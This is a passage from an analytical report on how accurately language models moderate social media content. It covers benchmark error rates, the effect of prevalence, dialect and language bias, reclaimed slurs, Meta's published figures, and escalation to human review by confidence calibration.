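Two of the researchers labelled every post independently, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. They judged each post on its own, without replies or linked pages. The models then received the same posts with Bluesky's rules in the prompt.

Majumdar and colleagues compare systems mainly by F1, for which the formula is:

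F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Google's Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67 on the random posts, for an F1 of 0.60. Bluesky's system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12, for an F1 of 0.22. The plain averages of precision and recall are close, at 0.61 for Gemini and 0.56 for Bluesky, but the F1 scores are further apart because F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall.

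These scores rest on a handful of violating posts. The published figures correspond to the following counts:

| System | Violations caught | Violations missed | Permitted posts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 16 | 8 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 16 | 8 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 15 | 9 | 19 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 14 | 10 | 31 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's system | 3 | 21 | 0 | 0.22 |

The scores cover 988 posts, 24 of them violations. The researchers had found about 27 violations among 1,000 posts, so a dozen posts seem to have dropped out before scoring. With so few violations, catching 16 of the 24 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 47% to 82%. Gemini's lead over Gemma 4, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), is nine fewer false alarms, and a different thousand posts might well have reversed it.

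The gap between 16 and 3 is too large to be due to chance, though Bluesky's score may be somewhat too low. The paper reports that Bluesky had labelled 0.6% of the random posts, twice the rate implied by the scores. If Bluesky had caught all three of the violations that dropped out, its recall would be 6 out of 27, or 22%.

Gemini's F1 was nearly three times Bluesky's, yet both systems made 21 mistakes. Bluesky's were all misses, while Gemini's were 8 misses and 13 false alarms. By the formula in the previous section, Gemini does better only if a miss is worse than a false alarm.

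Gemini scored much higher on the other sets. Its precision was 0.80 on the near-moderated posts and 0.88 on the moderated ones, as expected when violations make up more of the sample. But its recall rose too, from 0.67 on the random sample to 0.87 and 0.97. Bluesky had already found the moderated posts, so they probably include more of the obvious violations. A platform that tested Gemini only on its past decisions would conclude that the model misses 3% of violations, when it missed a third of those in the random sample.

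The researchers judged more than a third of the near-moderated posts to be violations that Bluesky had overlooked, and Gemini caught most of them. Bluesky's score of zero on this set means little by itself, because the researchers picked only posts that Bluesky had not moderated.

### What these rates mean for a million posts

Bluesky's users wrote 1.14 billion posts in the ten months of the study, so a million posts is about six hours of traffic. At 2.7% prevalence, 27,000 of those million posts break the rules. With a recall of 0.67, Gemini would catch about 18,100 and miss 8,900. With a precision of 0.55, it would also flag about 14,800 permitted posts, or 1.5% of permitted posts.

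Violations of a single rule are often much rarer than 2.7%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts nudity and sexual activity at 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21%. Those are shares of views rather than posts, but they suggest trying the calculation at 0.1%. If recall and the false-alarm rate among permitted posts stay the same, precision depends on prevalence (π) as follows:

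precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate]

| Per million posts | 2.7% prevalence | 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 27,000 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 18,100 | 670 |
| Missed | 8,900 | 330 |
| Permitted posts flagged | 14,800 | 15,200 |
| Precision | 55% | 4% |

At 0.1% prevalence, about 24 of every 25 flagged posts are permitted. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the model would have to flag only about one permitted post in 13,400, compared with one in 66 at Gemini's measured rate. A platform should not let a model with Gemini's error rates remove posts by itself under a rule that people break this rarely. It could use the model after a router has filtered out most permitted posts, raise the threshold for flagging and miss more violations, or have people check the flagged posts.

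The false-alarm rate would vary between platforms, because it depends on what the permitted posts are like. Gemini, GPT-5.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 flagged none of the 1,000 safe posts from news media, universities and similar accounts when given Bluesky's full rules. Their false alarms came from posts by ordinary users, who swear and joke more than institutions do.

### Detailed rules, examples and precedents

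Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words long, compared with 26,000 for Meta's. Majumdar and colleagues divided Bluesky's policy into short descriptions of the labels, the principles behind them, and detailed rules about what each label covers. Models given only the descriptions flagged far more than the human labellers did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%.

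The descriptions are broad: the one for "rude" covers "crude language and disrespectful comments, without constructive purpose", which would fit much ordinary swearing. The detailed rules narrow the labels and list exceptions. As described in the previous section, Dong and colleagues found that models flagged insults the rules allowed. The results here suggest that spelling out what is permitted can prevent some of these errors.

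Models can apply the same rules differently. Gemma 4 often labelled posts "rude" that Qwen3.5 labelled safe. When the researchers asked for supporting passages, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to cite the exceptions. Across the moderated posts, Gemma never cited about half of the policy's 177 rules.

Bluesky doesn't publish the instructions its human moderators follow, so the researchers partly reconstructed the detailed rules. For the automated labels, they had Claude Sonnet write rules from Hive's documentation. For rudeness, intolerance and threats, they had only some phrases from a Bluesky transparency report. The models might have done better on those three labels with the real instructions.

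The other way to guide a model is to show it past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues put ten posts for each label in the prompt, along with ten safe posts, and tried three ways of choosing the labelled ones:

- **Random:** any posts that had received the label.
- **Prototypical:** the most typical posts for the label. Software represents each post as a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects its meaning, and picks the posts closest to the average.
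- **Contextual:** the posts with that label most similar to the one under review.

Prototypical examples worked best, giving Gemini an F1 of 0.59, almost the same as with written rules. With examples, Gemma 4 caught 22 of the 24 violations instead of 16, but its false alarms rose from 22 to 48. Examples also take longer to process because they include pictures, and Gemma's speed fell from about 49 posts a minute to about 10.

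Contextual examples did badly because the models flagged too many posts, often as "rude". This is surprising because a human reviewer would presumably find similar cases the most helpful. The reason may be that Bluesky had labeled all the similar posts, so a harmless joke would appear next to the violations it most resembled, with no similar harmless jokes for comparison.

Precedents worked much better in a design that stores safe cases as well. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this design, which is the voting system discussed earlier under the paper's other title, *Case as Judge*. The researchers work at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese platform known abroad as RedNote, and tested the system on 50,000 of its posts about antagonism between men and women. Twenty expert moderators sorted the posts into four levels of risk.

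A specially trained model turns each post into a short structured summary that keeps the riskiest phrases word for word. Software converts the summary into an embedding and finds the 16 closest cases in a library of 40,000. Each stored case has its own similarity threshold and votes for its label only if the new post is close enough. The label with the most votes wins, without a language model making the final decision. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a person.

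The researchers then changed the policy, which gave 10,000 of the posts a new correct label. Operators changed the labels in the library but did not change the models. Average precision across the four levels fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, and recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. For a fine-tuned model (one trained further on labelled posts), both measures fell from about 77% to 65%.

That comparison favours the voting system, because relabelling gave it many of the new answers, while at least one rival kept its old examples. Lu, Li and colleagues' method also needs somebody to decide the right answers after a change of policy, although they call it "training-free". If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 library cases needed new labels. Their test also doesn't show how many false alarms the system would raise in live traffic, where violations are much rarer than in most test sets.

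### Why a guard model did worse than its base model

Llama Guard 4 is a guard model based on Llama 4 Scout, a general model. On the random posts, Scout caught 20 of the 24 violations and flagged 46 permitted posts, while Llama Guard 4 caught 10 violations and flagged 104 permitted posts. Llama Guard 4 also flagged 15% of the safe posts, compared with 2% for Scout.

The guard model was trained on a fixed list of harms, and posts can break Bluesky's rules without matching anything on that list. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced the list with Bluesky's policy in the prompt, the guard model's F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.24, still well below the general model's 0.44. They conclude that training on fixed categories made the model harder to redirect with a prompt.

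That can't be the whole explanation, because Shieldstral, another guard model in the test, was trained to follow whatever policy it is given, and its F1 of 0.13 was also far below its base model's 0.35. It caught 23 of the 24 violations but flagged a third of the random posts. Perhaps guard models flag too much because their training data contains so many violations, though the study didn't test this.

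### Are people better?

ModerationBench allows a rough comparison with human reviewers. The two researchers initially disagreed on 31 of the random posts, more than they eventually judged to be violations. If every disagreement was about whether a post broke the rules at all, one of them was wrong each time, judged by the final label. They would then have averaged 15 or 16 mistakes each, compared with Gemini's 21. The comparison favors the humans because they settled most of the disputed labels themselves. They were also researchers rather than professional moderators.

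*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with Bluesky's moderators at identifying rude posts. The models gave the same answer as the moderators on 84% to 91% of posts. The moderators and two of the researchers, compared in pairs, agreed on 83% to 92%, so the models agreed with the moderators about as often as people agreed with each other.

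About 40% of the posts in this comparison carried Bluesky's "rude" label. In a sample of 4.3 million text posts, Chou and colleagues had found only 26 with that label. High agreement on the balanced set is therefore weak evidence about how many false alarms the models would raise on ordinary traffic.

Trained people still do clearly better than the models on some cases, such as those in the *RuleSafe-VL* test, which depend on how several rules and exceptions interact.

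Human moderators can review only a small part of what users post, and they often review it late. More than 80% of the "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" labels that Chou and colleagues examined came at least a day after the post. Bluesky's moderators may never have seen most of the posts they missed, so the many misses aren't evidence of poor judgement. Users wrote about 2,600 posts a minute during the ModerationBench study, and roughly 53 copies of Gemma 4 running at the speed the researchers measured could have processed them all.

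### Meta's figures

In a statement that Harrison Dupré quotes, Meta says that in its latest tests its models made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations.

Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, of which 900 break the rules and 100 don't. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the models would remove 990 violating posts and 87 permitted ones, and precision would rise from 90% to about 92%. The improvement per post would be fairly small, but at Meta's scale it would affect a great many people.

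The statement doesn't specify whether "mistakes" includes misses, what content the tests covered, or whether the human reviewers were contractors or senior staff. In March, Meta said that for adult sexual solicitation its new systems caught twice as many violations as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If that result is comparable with the overall average, the gains in other areas must be much smaller, and the models could do worse than people in some. Some Meta employees dispute that the systems are ready.

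Meta also publishes the precision of its enforcement as a whole. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first figures, more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gave no new percentage for the last quarter of 2025 and described the rate of mistakes as consistent apart from a brief software fault. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of the first half of 2026.

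Even at that level, the number of wrongful removals is very large. *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* (Nightingale) reports that Meta estimates it made more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta emphasizes that it removed less than 0.1% of all content by mistake. That percentage would be small even if half of all removals were wrong, because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post.

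Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company estimates precision. Staff sample the content that Meta has acted on, and people label each item as violating or not. Two people may review the same item, with a third to break a tie. The estimate is the share of the sample labeled as violating, and Meta reports a range to allow for sampling error.

This method measures false alarms but not misses, because the sample includes only content the system acted on. Social Media Today criticized the 2025 figures, arguing that a company that removes far less content will naturally make fewer mistakes, and pointed to a 20% drop in Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment. Unlike the number of mistakes, precision doesn't automatically improve when removals fall, but it tends to rise if a platform stops acting on doubtful cases.

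A single percentage can also hide a serious problem with one rule. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reports that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items each quarter but fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement. If, for example, 93% of 200 million spam removals were correct but only half of 8 million violence removals were, overall precision would still be 91%. Meta measures precision separately for different rules to count its mistakes, but its headline figures combine the rules.

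The published figures also mix decisions by people, older classifiers and language models, so they can't show whether the models are better than the people they replace. To find out, outsiders would need the test posts or a random sample of live decisions, with separate results for each rule, language and type of reviewer. They would also need an estimate of recall, which Meta doesn't give.

Prevalence is the closest measure Meta publishes. Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10%–0.11% of views to 0.07%–0.08%, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. The drop is some evidence that Facebook is missing fewer violations. But prevalence also depends on what people post and what Facebook recommends, and Meta is starting to use AI to measure it.

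### When there may be no right answer

All of these figures rest on the assumption that each post has a correct label. In *Content moderation by LLM*, Huang (2025) argues that accuracy is the wrong aim for hard cases, because moderation is a form of governance and the legitimacy of its decisions matters most. Huang wants platforms to handle easy cases accurately, quickly and transparently and, in hard cases, to give reasons and let users take part. In Huang's view, language models would help most by separating hard cases from easy ones, explaining decisions and finding context for human reviewers.

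ModerationBench offers some support for this. When Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 disagreed about a post, two of the researchers independently judged which decision was better. They often disagreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When one model said "rude" and the other said "safe", the researchers preferred the same decision only 40% of the time. In those cases, which answer counts as an error depends mostly on who is judging.

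But the two researchers agreed from the start on 969 of the 1,000 random posts, and a model that misses a clear threat has made a mistake. Decisions still need checking when the model gives reasons, because those reasons can be baseless.

Accuracy and legitimacy require different tests. For posts on which several trained reviewers agree, a platform can count the model's errors. For the rest, it can report how often the reviewers disagreed and whether the model identified the case as disputed. *The Gray Area* (2026) does part of this by scoring models separately on Reddit cases that moderators disputed and cases that they didn't. Huang's proposal depends on separating disputed posts from easy ones accurately. If a model treats a disputed post as easy, the user gets a quick automatic decision instead of the reasons and chance to respond that Huang wants for such cases.

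## Whose speech do the models misjudge more often?

A model's average error rate can look acceptable while one group of users suffers most of the false alarms and another most of the misses. Suppose a platform serves two language communities. Each writes 1,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules.

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted posts flagged | 63 of 900 (7%) | 7 of 900 (0.8%) |
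| Violating posts missed | 7 of 100 (7%) | 63 of 100 (63%) |
| Accuracy | 93% | 93% |

People in A lose nine times as many permitted posts as people in B, but most of the abuse in B stays up. Accuracy is the same for both communities, so measuring it alone would not reveal these differences. Measuring only false alarms would make B seem better served.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, found a milder version of this with real models. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether its comments were sexist. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had an F1 score, averaged over the two classes, of 0.80. The better of two small Arabic models, trained on about 1,500 labelled comments from each dialect, scored 0.77. But 71% to 86% of GPT's errors were false alarms, while the small models' errors were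 split about evenly between false alarms and missed sexist comments.

The two kinds of model also made errors on different comments. GPT wrongly flagged 89 comments in the combined test set that the small models did not, and 35 of them gave religious advice on modesty, such as telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation. All three native speakers had judged 23 of those 35 not sexist. The small models missed 73 sexist comments that GPT caught, including 20 that prescribed roles for women, such as obedience to a husband. A platform that chose GPT over a small model would wrongly remove more comments from religious users but leave up less sexism.

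### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur used against them, saying it with affection or pride. The *Policy Over Purpose* audit tested whether models can distinguish reclaimed use from abuse. It used 300 English texts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word (against gay men) and the b-word (against women). Nearly half came from Twitter, and most of the rest came from a dataset of texts written to fool classifiers. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each text. For about 59% of the texts, a majority of the labellers judged the use to be reclaimed.

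The audit covered four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a small model called WildChat) and four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). Perspective API served as the older baseline. The analysis had five layers.

| Layer | What they examined | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | How each system's rules treat reclaimed slurs | Llama Guard's rule covers speech that demeans people, but it often flagged friendly uses as hate |
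| Decision | Whether the labels match the community's | Agreement was close to chance |
| Reasoning | Which words the models' explanations contain | For the n-word, models rarely named Black people unless the prompt raised group membership |
| Disparity | How results differ by slur | Models did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word |
| Steering | Whether definitions in the prompt help | Four systems improved and two got worse |

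The models' agreement with the community, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all the texts, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the n-word, only Llama 3.1 scored above zero, at 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, both with definitions in the prompt.

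Some of this disagreement comes from the test's design. The human labellers had to assume that the author belonged to the community. The basic prompt didn't include this assumption, and WildGuard, Llama Guard and Perspective API received only the text. Someone who sees the n-word in a stranger's post could reasonably reach a different verdict from the labellers. The result is still relevant to platforms, which often don't know who the author is either, but it doesn't purely measure how well models recognize reclaimed language.

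The longer prompt added the missing assumption along with definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. The models then filled their explanations with words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", whichever label they chose. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was *derogatory*.

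The effect on decisions was less consistent. When Gemma 2 changed a label, it usually corrected a mistake, but Llama 3.1 and WildChat usually introduced one. ShieldGemma improved the most: its F1 for finding reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a sentence saying that such use is not a violation. But the sentence also lowered its estimated probability of a violation for abusive texts. For the n-word, the average drop was 0.15 for reclaimed uses and 0.13 for derogatory ones. ShieldGemma had mostly become more lenient, and its F1 was still below the score of about 0.74 it would have got by always answering "reclaimed".

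The definitions changed some decisions, but there is little sign that they helped the models tell the two uses apart. A definition describes what counts as reclaimed use, but applying it takes knowledge of how people in the community talk to each other. These models date from around 2024, and newer ones may have more of that knowledge.

### Mentions of identity and dialect

Hate speech often names the group it attacks, so a classifier can learn to treat the name as a sign of hate. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in commercial moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. They sent about five million queries in 2024, using four English datasets in which about half the texts were hateful.

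In one experiment, researchers replaced the name of a marginalised group with that of a dominant one without changing the rest of the sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the dominant group's name. The bias didn't affect every group, as terms for Latinx people often scored lower than "White". OpenAI's service showed the smallest differences overall.

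The same reliance on words can make a service miss hateful statements and flag harmless ones. On ToxiGen, where much of the hate is implied, the services missed between 33% and 75% of the hateful statements. On HateXplain, which contains more explicit language, they flagged between 41% and 77% of the harmless posts. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so it flagged at least 185 harmless ones.

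Hartmann and colleagues found that the services most often wrongly flagged content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people, including replies that argued against hate. They more often missed attacks on disabled, Asian and Latinx people. Some of the apparent errors came from the benchmark's labels. When two of the researchers reread a sample, they judged 2% to 13% of the apparent false alarms to be hateful, depending on the service. The services may also have changed since 2024.

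In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) review a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, and found that it gave text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as text in Standard American English. How many more wrongful removals this would cause depends on the score at which posts are removed. If the average rose from 0.05 to 0.09, few extra posts would cross a threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.07 could lead to many more removals.

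Neither result shows that today's large models flag the dialect too often. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gives a reason to suspect that they do, although it tested how models continue a text, not how they judge whether it breaks a rule. Six open-weight models tended to continue in the standard dialect even when the preceding text was in African American English, and double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered the strongest bias.

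### Languages with little training data

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, provide unusually good data for comparing languages because they started from random tweets. They took 30,000 tweets in each of eight languages, all posted on one day in September 2022, and had three people label each tweet. They measured how well Perspective API ranked hateful tweets above the rest using average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly the share of hateful tweets for a random one.

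| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.21 |
| German | 74 | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.02 |

The rarity of hateful tweets doesn't explain the differences between languages, although it does make a high score harder to reach. Turkish had nearly five times as many hateful tweets as Portuguese but a tenth of the score. Scores were lower for English, the language with the most training data, than for French, Spanish, Portuguese and, slightly, German. GPT-5.1, a much newer system, also caught most of the hateful tweets only by flagging many permitted ones.

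Sabadin and colleagues compared five open systems, from a keyword list to two recent guard models, in eleven languages. Their test cases pair hateful sentences with harmless ones that share a slur or swear word, such as an insult to women and "That's a great fucking idea." The systems were less accurate than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language.

More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. The gap between the best- and worst-served languages therefore grew as the systems improved. A language that a system handled poorly could also look the most fairly treated because it had the fewest false alarms, as with Community B in the invented example.

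Performance can also vary between dialects of the same language. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.84 on comments in Moroccan Arabic, 0.78 on those in Saudi Arabic and 0.74 on those in Egyptian Arabic. The gap was wider for models built for Arabic. Neither the mix of comments nor their distance from standard Arabic explained most of the gap. However, different people labelled each dialect, and they may have applied different standards.

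### Three causes, and what has been tried

**Uneven training data.** *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because automatic quality filters remove it. Labelled examples can also be skewed. Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences in HateXplain that contained neutral names for marginalised groups were labelled "hate". A classifier trained on such data is likely to treat the names themselves as signs of hate.

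Local examples help models judge speech more accurately. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) tested models on Southeast Asian languages and found that several open models did poorly on Tamil and Tagalog. Further training on local hate speech data raised precision for every model. In the Arabic study, the small models trained on local comments beat four larger Arabic-centred models without such training. Adding a few labelled examples to the large models' prompts raised their scores in 35 of 40 settings, by 0.04 on average. However, instructions in English worked better than instructions in Arabic in 34 of 40 settings.

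*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested activation steering, which changes a model's internal numerical values as it runs, without retraining. Steering improved the match with the surrounding dialect about twice as much as the best alternative. The same adjustment might not reduce false alarms in moderation, and would need to be tested there.

ShieldGemma's written policy prohibits racial slurs without distinguishing between speakers. More data in a language won't solve this when the same words can be harmful or harmless depending on who says them. Sabadin and colleagues give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming from an unknown adult but innocent from an older brother planning a surprise present.

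One possible remedy is to tell the model about the author and the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which such information improved moderation, and the Meta prompt described in the first section already includes an account's biography and recent posts. To use this approach for reclaimed slurs, though, a platform would have to guess its users' race or sexuality, and abusive users could claim to belong to the group that reclaimed the slur. The definitions in *Policy Over Purpose* avoid that problem but had mixed results. In the Arabic study, GPT made fewer false alarms with the human labellers' own definition of sexism than with a gender-neutral one, but false alarms remained its main type of error.

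**Disagreement among labellers.** Two of the three Moroccan labellers called 53% to 54% of comments sexist, and the third called 35% sexist. GPT agreed with the first two on 83% to 85% of comments and with the third on only 73%, so its measured error rate depends partly on which labellers the researchers hired. In another study that Sabadin and colleagues review, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Telling labellers the likely dialect of a tweet made them less likely to call it offensive, so this is an easy way to improve the data.

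Bazaid and Zubiaga also trained the small models on the split of votes, so that a comment that two of three people called sexist got a target of two thirds. The models' predictions mostly moved closer to the labellers on disputed comments and further from them on unanimous ones, while overall scores barely changed. None of the models could reliably pick out the disputed comments. GPT scored between 0.54 and 0.62 at ranking them above the unanimous ones, where 0.5 is chance. This is a serious obstacle to Huang's proposal to handle disputed posts differently from easy ones.

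Making the model more lenient can easily reduce false alarms for one group, but it also leaves that group with less protection, so any remedy needs to be tested for both false alarms and missed harmful content.

### Testing Meta's 98% claim

Meta says that its newer systems can adapt to subcultures and regional slang, and that they cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. The 98% figure describes coverage and gives no error rates. It also counts people rather than languages, so a Kenyan who speaks English and Kikuyu could count as covered even if the system handles Kikuyu badly. The figure could therefore be accurate even if, as Global Voices' *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026) reports, Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy are the only African languages that moderation systems handle with any consistency.

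Meta has promised to switch to the new systems only once they beat the existing ones. That is a demanding condition in English, but in a language outside the 80 or so that the older systems covered, the existing automated system may be so weak that a new one could beat it and still perform poorly.

To test the claim, outsiders would need the list of languages and, for each one, a random sample of posts that several native speakers have labelled. The sample should include the main dialects and posts that mix languages or use a script other than the language's usual one. Meta could then publish false-alarm and miss rates for the new system, the old one and human reviewers, along with results on paired cases such as reclaimed and hostile uses of the same slur.

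The samples would have to be large. Tonneau and colleagues found only 32 hateful tweets among 30,000 in Portuguese. If a system caught 16 of them, its true recall could be from about 34% to 66%. With hundreds of languages, some would look badly served by chance alone, so the gap between the best and worst results would exaggerate the real inequality. Meta could reduce the uncertainty by labelling extra posts that look suspicious and weighting the results to match normal traffic.

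Part of this work may already exist, since Meta could probably break its precision estimates down by language. Measuring missed violations would require new samples of posts the system left up.

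## Can human review and appeals catch the mistakes?

Human review and user appeals both catch some of a model's mistakes. Escalating doubtful cases to a human reviewer tends to miss the errors that the model makes with high confidence. Users can appeal after the platform has acted, but appeals seldom bring up violating posts that the model left alone. Reviewers' time is also scarce, and in some experiments people followed a model's wrong suggestion.

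### Escalation by confidence

In the simplest design, the model decides when its confidence is above a threshold, and a person decides the rest. With a threshold of 90%, the system would remove a post that the model labels a violation with 97% confidence and send one that it labels a violation with 70% confidence to a person. For this to work, the confidence scores have to roughly match how often the model is right, and the less confident decisions have to be wrong more often.

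Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. Researchers sort decisions into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of decisions in group b and N is the total. If a model's average confidence in one group is 95% and it is right on 75% of those decisions, the gap for that group is 0.20.

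On the balanced Safety-Flag test, Hu found that all six general models were overconfident. Their calibration errors ranged from 0.126 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. Much of this is easy to correct with temperature scaling, which shrinks every confidence score towards 50% by the same rule:

rescaled P(flag) = 1 / [1 + exp(−z / T)], where z = ln [P(flag) / P(do not flag)]

Hu chose the value of T that best fitted one half of the labelled items and tested it on the other half. For Gemma-2-9B, T was about 6.2, which turns a stated confidence of 99% into about 68%. Rescaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6, depending on the model.

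Temperature scaling changed no decisions, because a probability above one half stays above one half. It also kept the scores in the same order, so the least confident half of the items stayed the same. A platform would gain a more meaningful threshold, but it would have to fit the temperature T on its own posts, since violations are far rarer in most feeds than in Hu's test.

How many errors escalation can catch depends on how well the model's confidence scores rank its wrong decisions below its correct ones. Coverage is the share of decisions left to the model, and selective risk is the error rate on that share. The last column of this table, calculated from Hu's figures, gives the share of the model's errors that would never reach a reviewer if people reviewed only the less confident half of its decisions.

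| Model | Risk at 100% coverage | Risk at 80% | Risk at 50% | Errors that escape review at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.073 | 0.044 | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.126 | 0.084 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.205 | 0.137 | 0.084 | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.255 | 0.209 | 0.120 | 24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.322 | 0.290 | 0.247 | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.433 | 0.332 | 36% |

Sending half the items to human review halved Gemma's error rate on the rest, but OLMo was still wrong on almost a quarter of the items it kept. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models that Hu ranked, meaning its confidence was close to its accuracy on average, but its confidence was a poor guide to which decisions were right.

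Confident errors escape review because confidence reflects how strongly a model prefers one answer over the other. A model that has learned to treat a word as a sign of hate can be as confident in flagging a friendly use of the word as an abusive one. OLMo missed more than half of the harmful items and was more overconfident on them than on benign ones, with calibration errors of 0.310 and 0.063 respectively.

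A platform can estimate how many confident errors it makes by having people review a random sample of confident decisions. This works better for measuring errors than for catching them. At Gemini 3.5's error rates on Bluesky, a reviewer who checked 1,000 posts that the model had passed would find only about eight misses.

### Predicting when the model is wrong

Instead of relying on one confidence score, a platform can train a second model to predict the first one's errors. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built such a system in four steps:

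1. The language model answers with a number: 0 for "no", 1 for "yes", 2 if the evidence is inconclusive, and 3 if the rule's definition doesn't settle the case.
2. Software records the probabilities of the possible answers, the confidence that the model states in words or figures, and whether it answered 2 or 3.
3. A small statistical model, trained on decisions with known right answers, uses these signals to estimate the probability that the language model is correct.
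4. If the estimate is below a threshold, the case goes to a person.

The two "inconclusive" answers could save reviewers some time. A post that lacks context can go to a senior reviewer, and one that the rules don't cover can go to the people who write the rules.

In one test on English texts, GPT-4o mini got 150 of about 900 decisions wrong. The table compares the trained predictor with the best simple method, which escalates a case when the model's two most likely answers have similar probabilities. The numbers of errors caught follow from the published F1 scores. The last two columns give a weighted total of reviews and remaining errors, with each remaining error counting as 1, and assume that reviewers are always right.

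| Method | Cases escalated | Errors caught | Cost if a review costs 0.64 of an error | Cost if a review costs 0.1 of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the model | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Gap between top two answers | 331 | 117 | 245 | 66 |
| Trained predictor | 148 | 105 | 140 | 60 |

The predictor caught nearly as many errors with less than half the reviews, which is a real improvement. The savings are smaller than the paper suggests, however. Bachar and colleagues report that the expected cost fell from $132 with the simple method to $38 with the predictor, compared with $127 for always trusting the model. They used this formula:

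cost = c_error × errors missed + (c_review − c_error) × errors caught + c_review × needless reviews

This double-counts the benefit of catching an error, since a caught error drops out of the first term and is also subtracted in the second. With this corrected, and at the paper's cost ratio of 0.64, using the predictor costs only about 7% less than never reviewing anything. Escalation saves much more when errors are expensive compared with reviews.

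Bachar and colleagues based their estimate of an error's cost on the business a company would lose when dissatisfied customers left. A platform that also counted the harm to a user who loses an account, or to the target of a missed threat, would want more reviews.

The results on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages were uneven. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the reported cost fell by 22%, mostly because people did less of the reviewing. The predictor escalated only 20 videos and, judging by the published scores, caught about 8 of the 45 errors. The team also found that making models reason before answering inflated their confidence, which fits Liu and colleagues' earlier finding.

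### How many posts people can review

Even a perfect escalation rule is limited by the number of reviewers. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and people review those at the top of the list. The number of tweets that people can review each day is:

tweets reviewed = M × r × h / k

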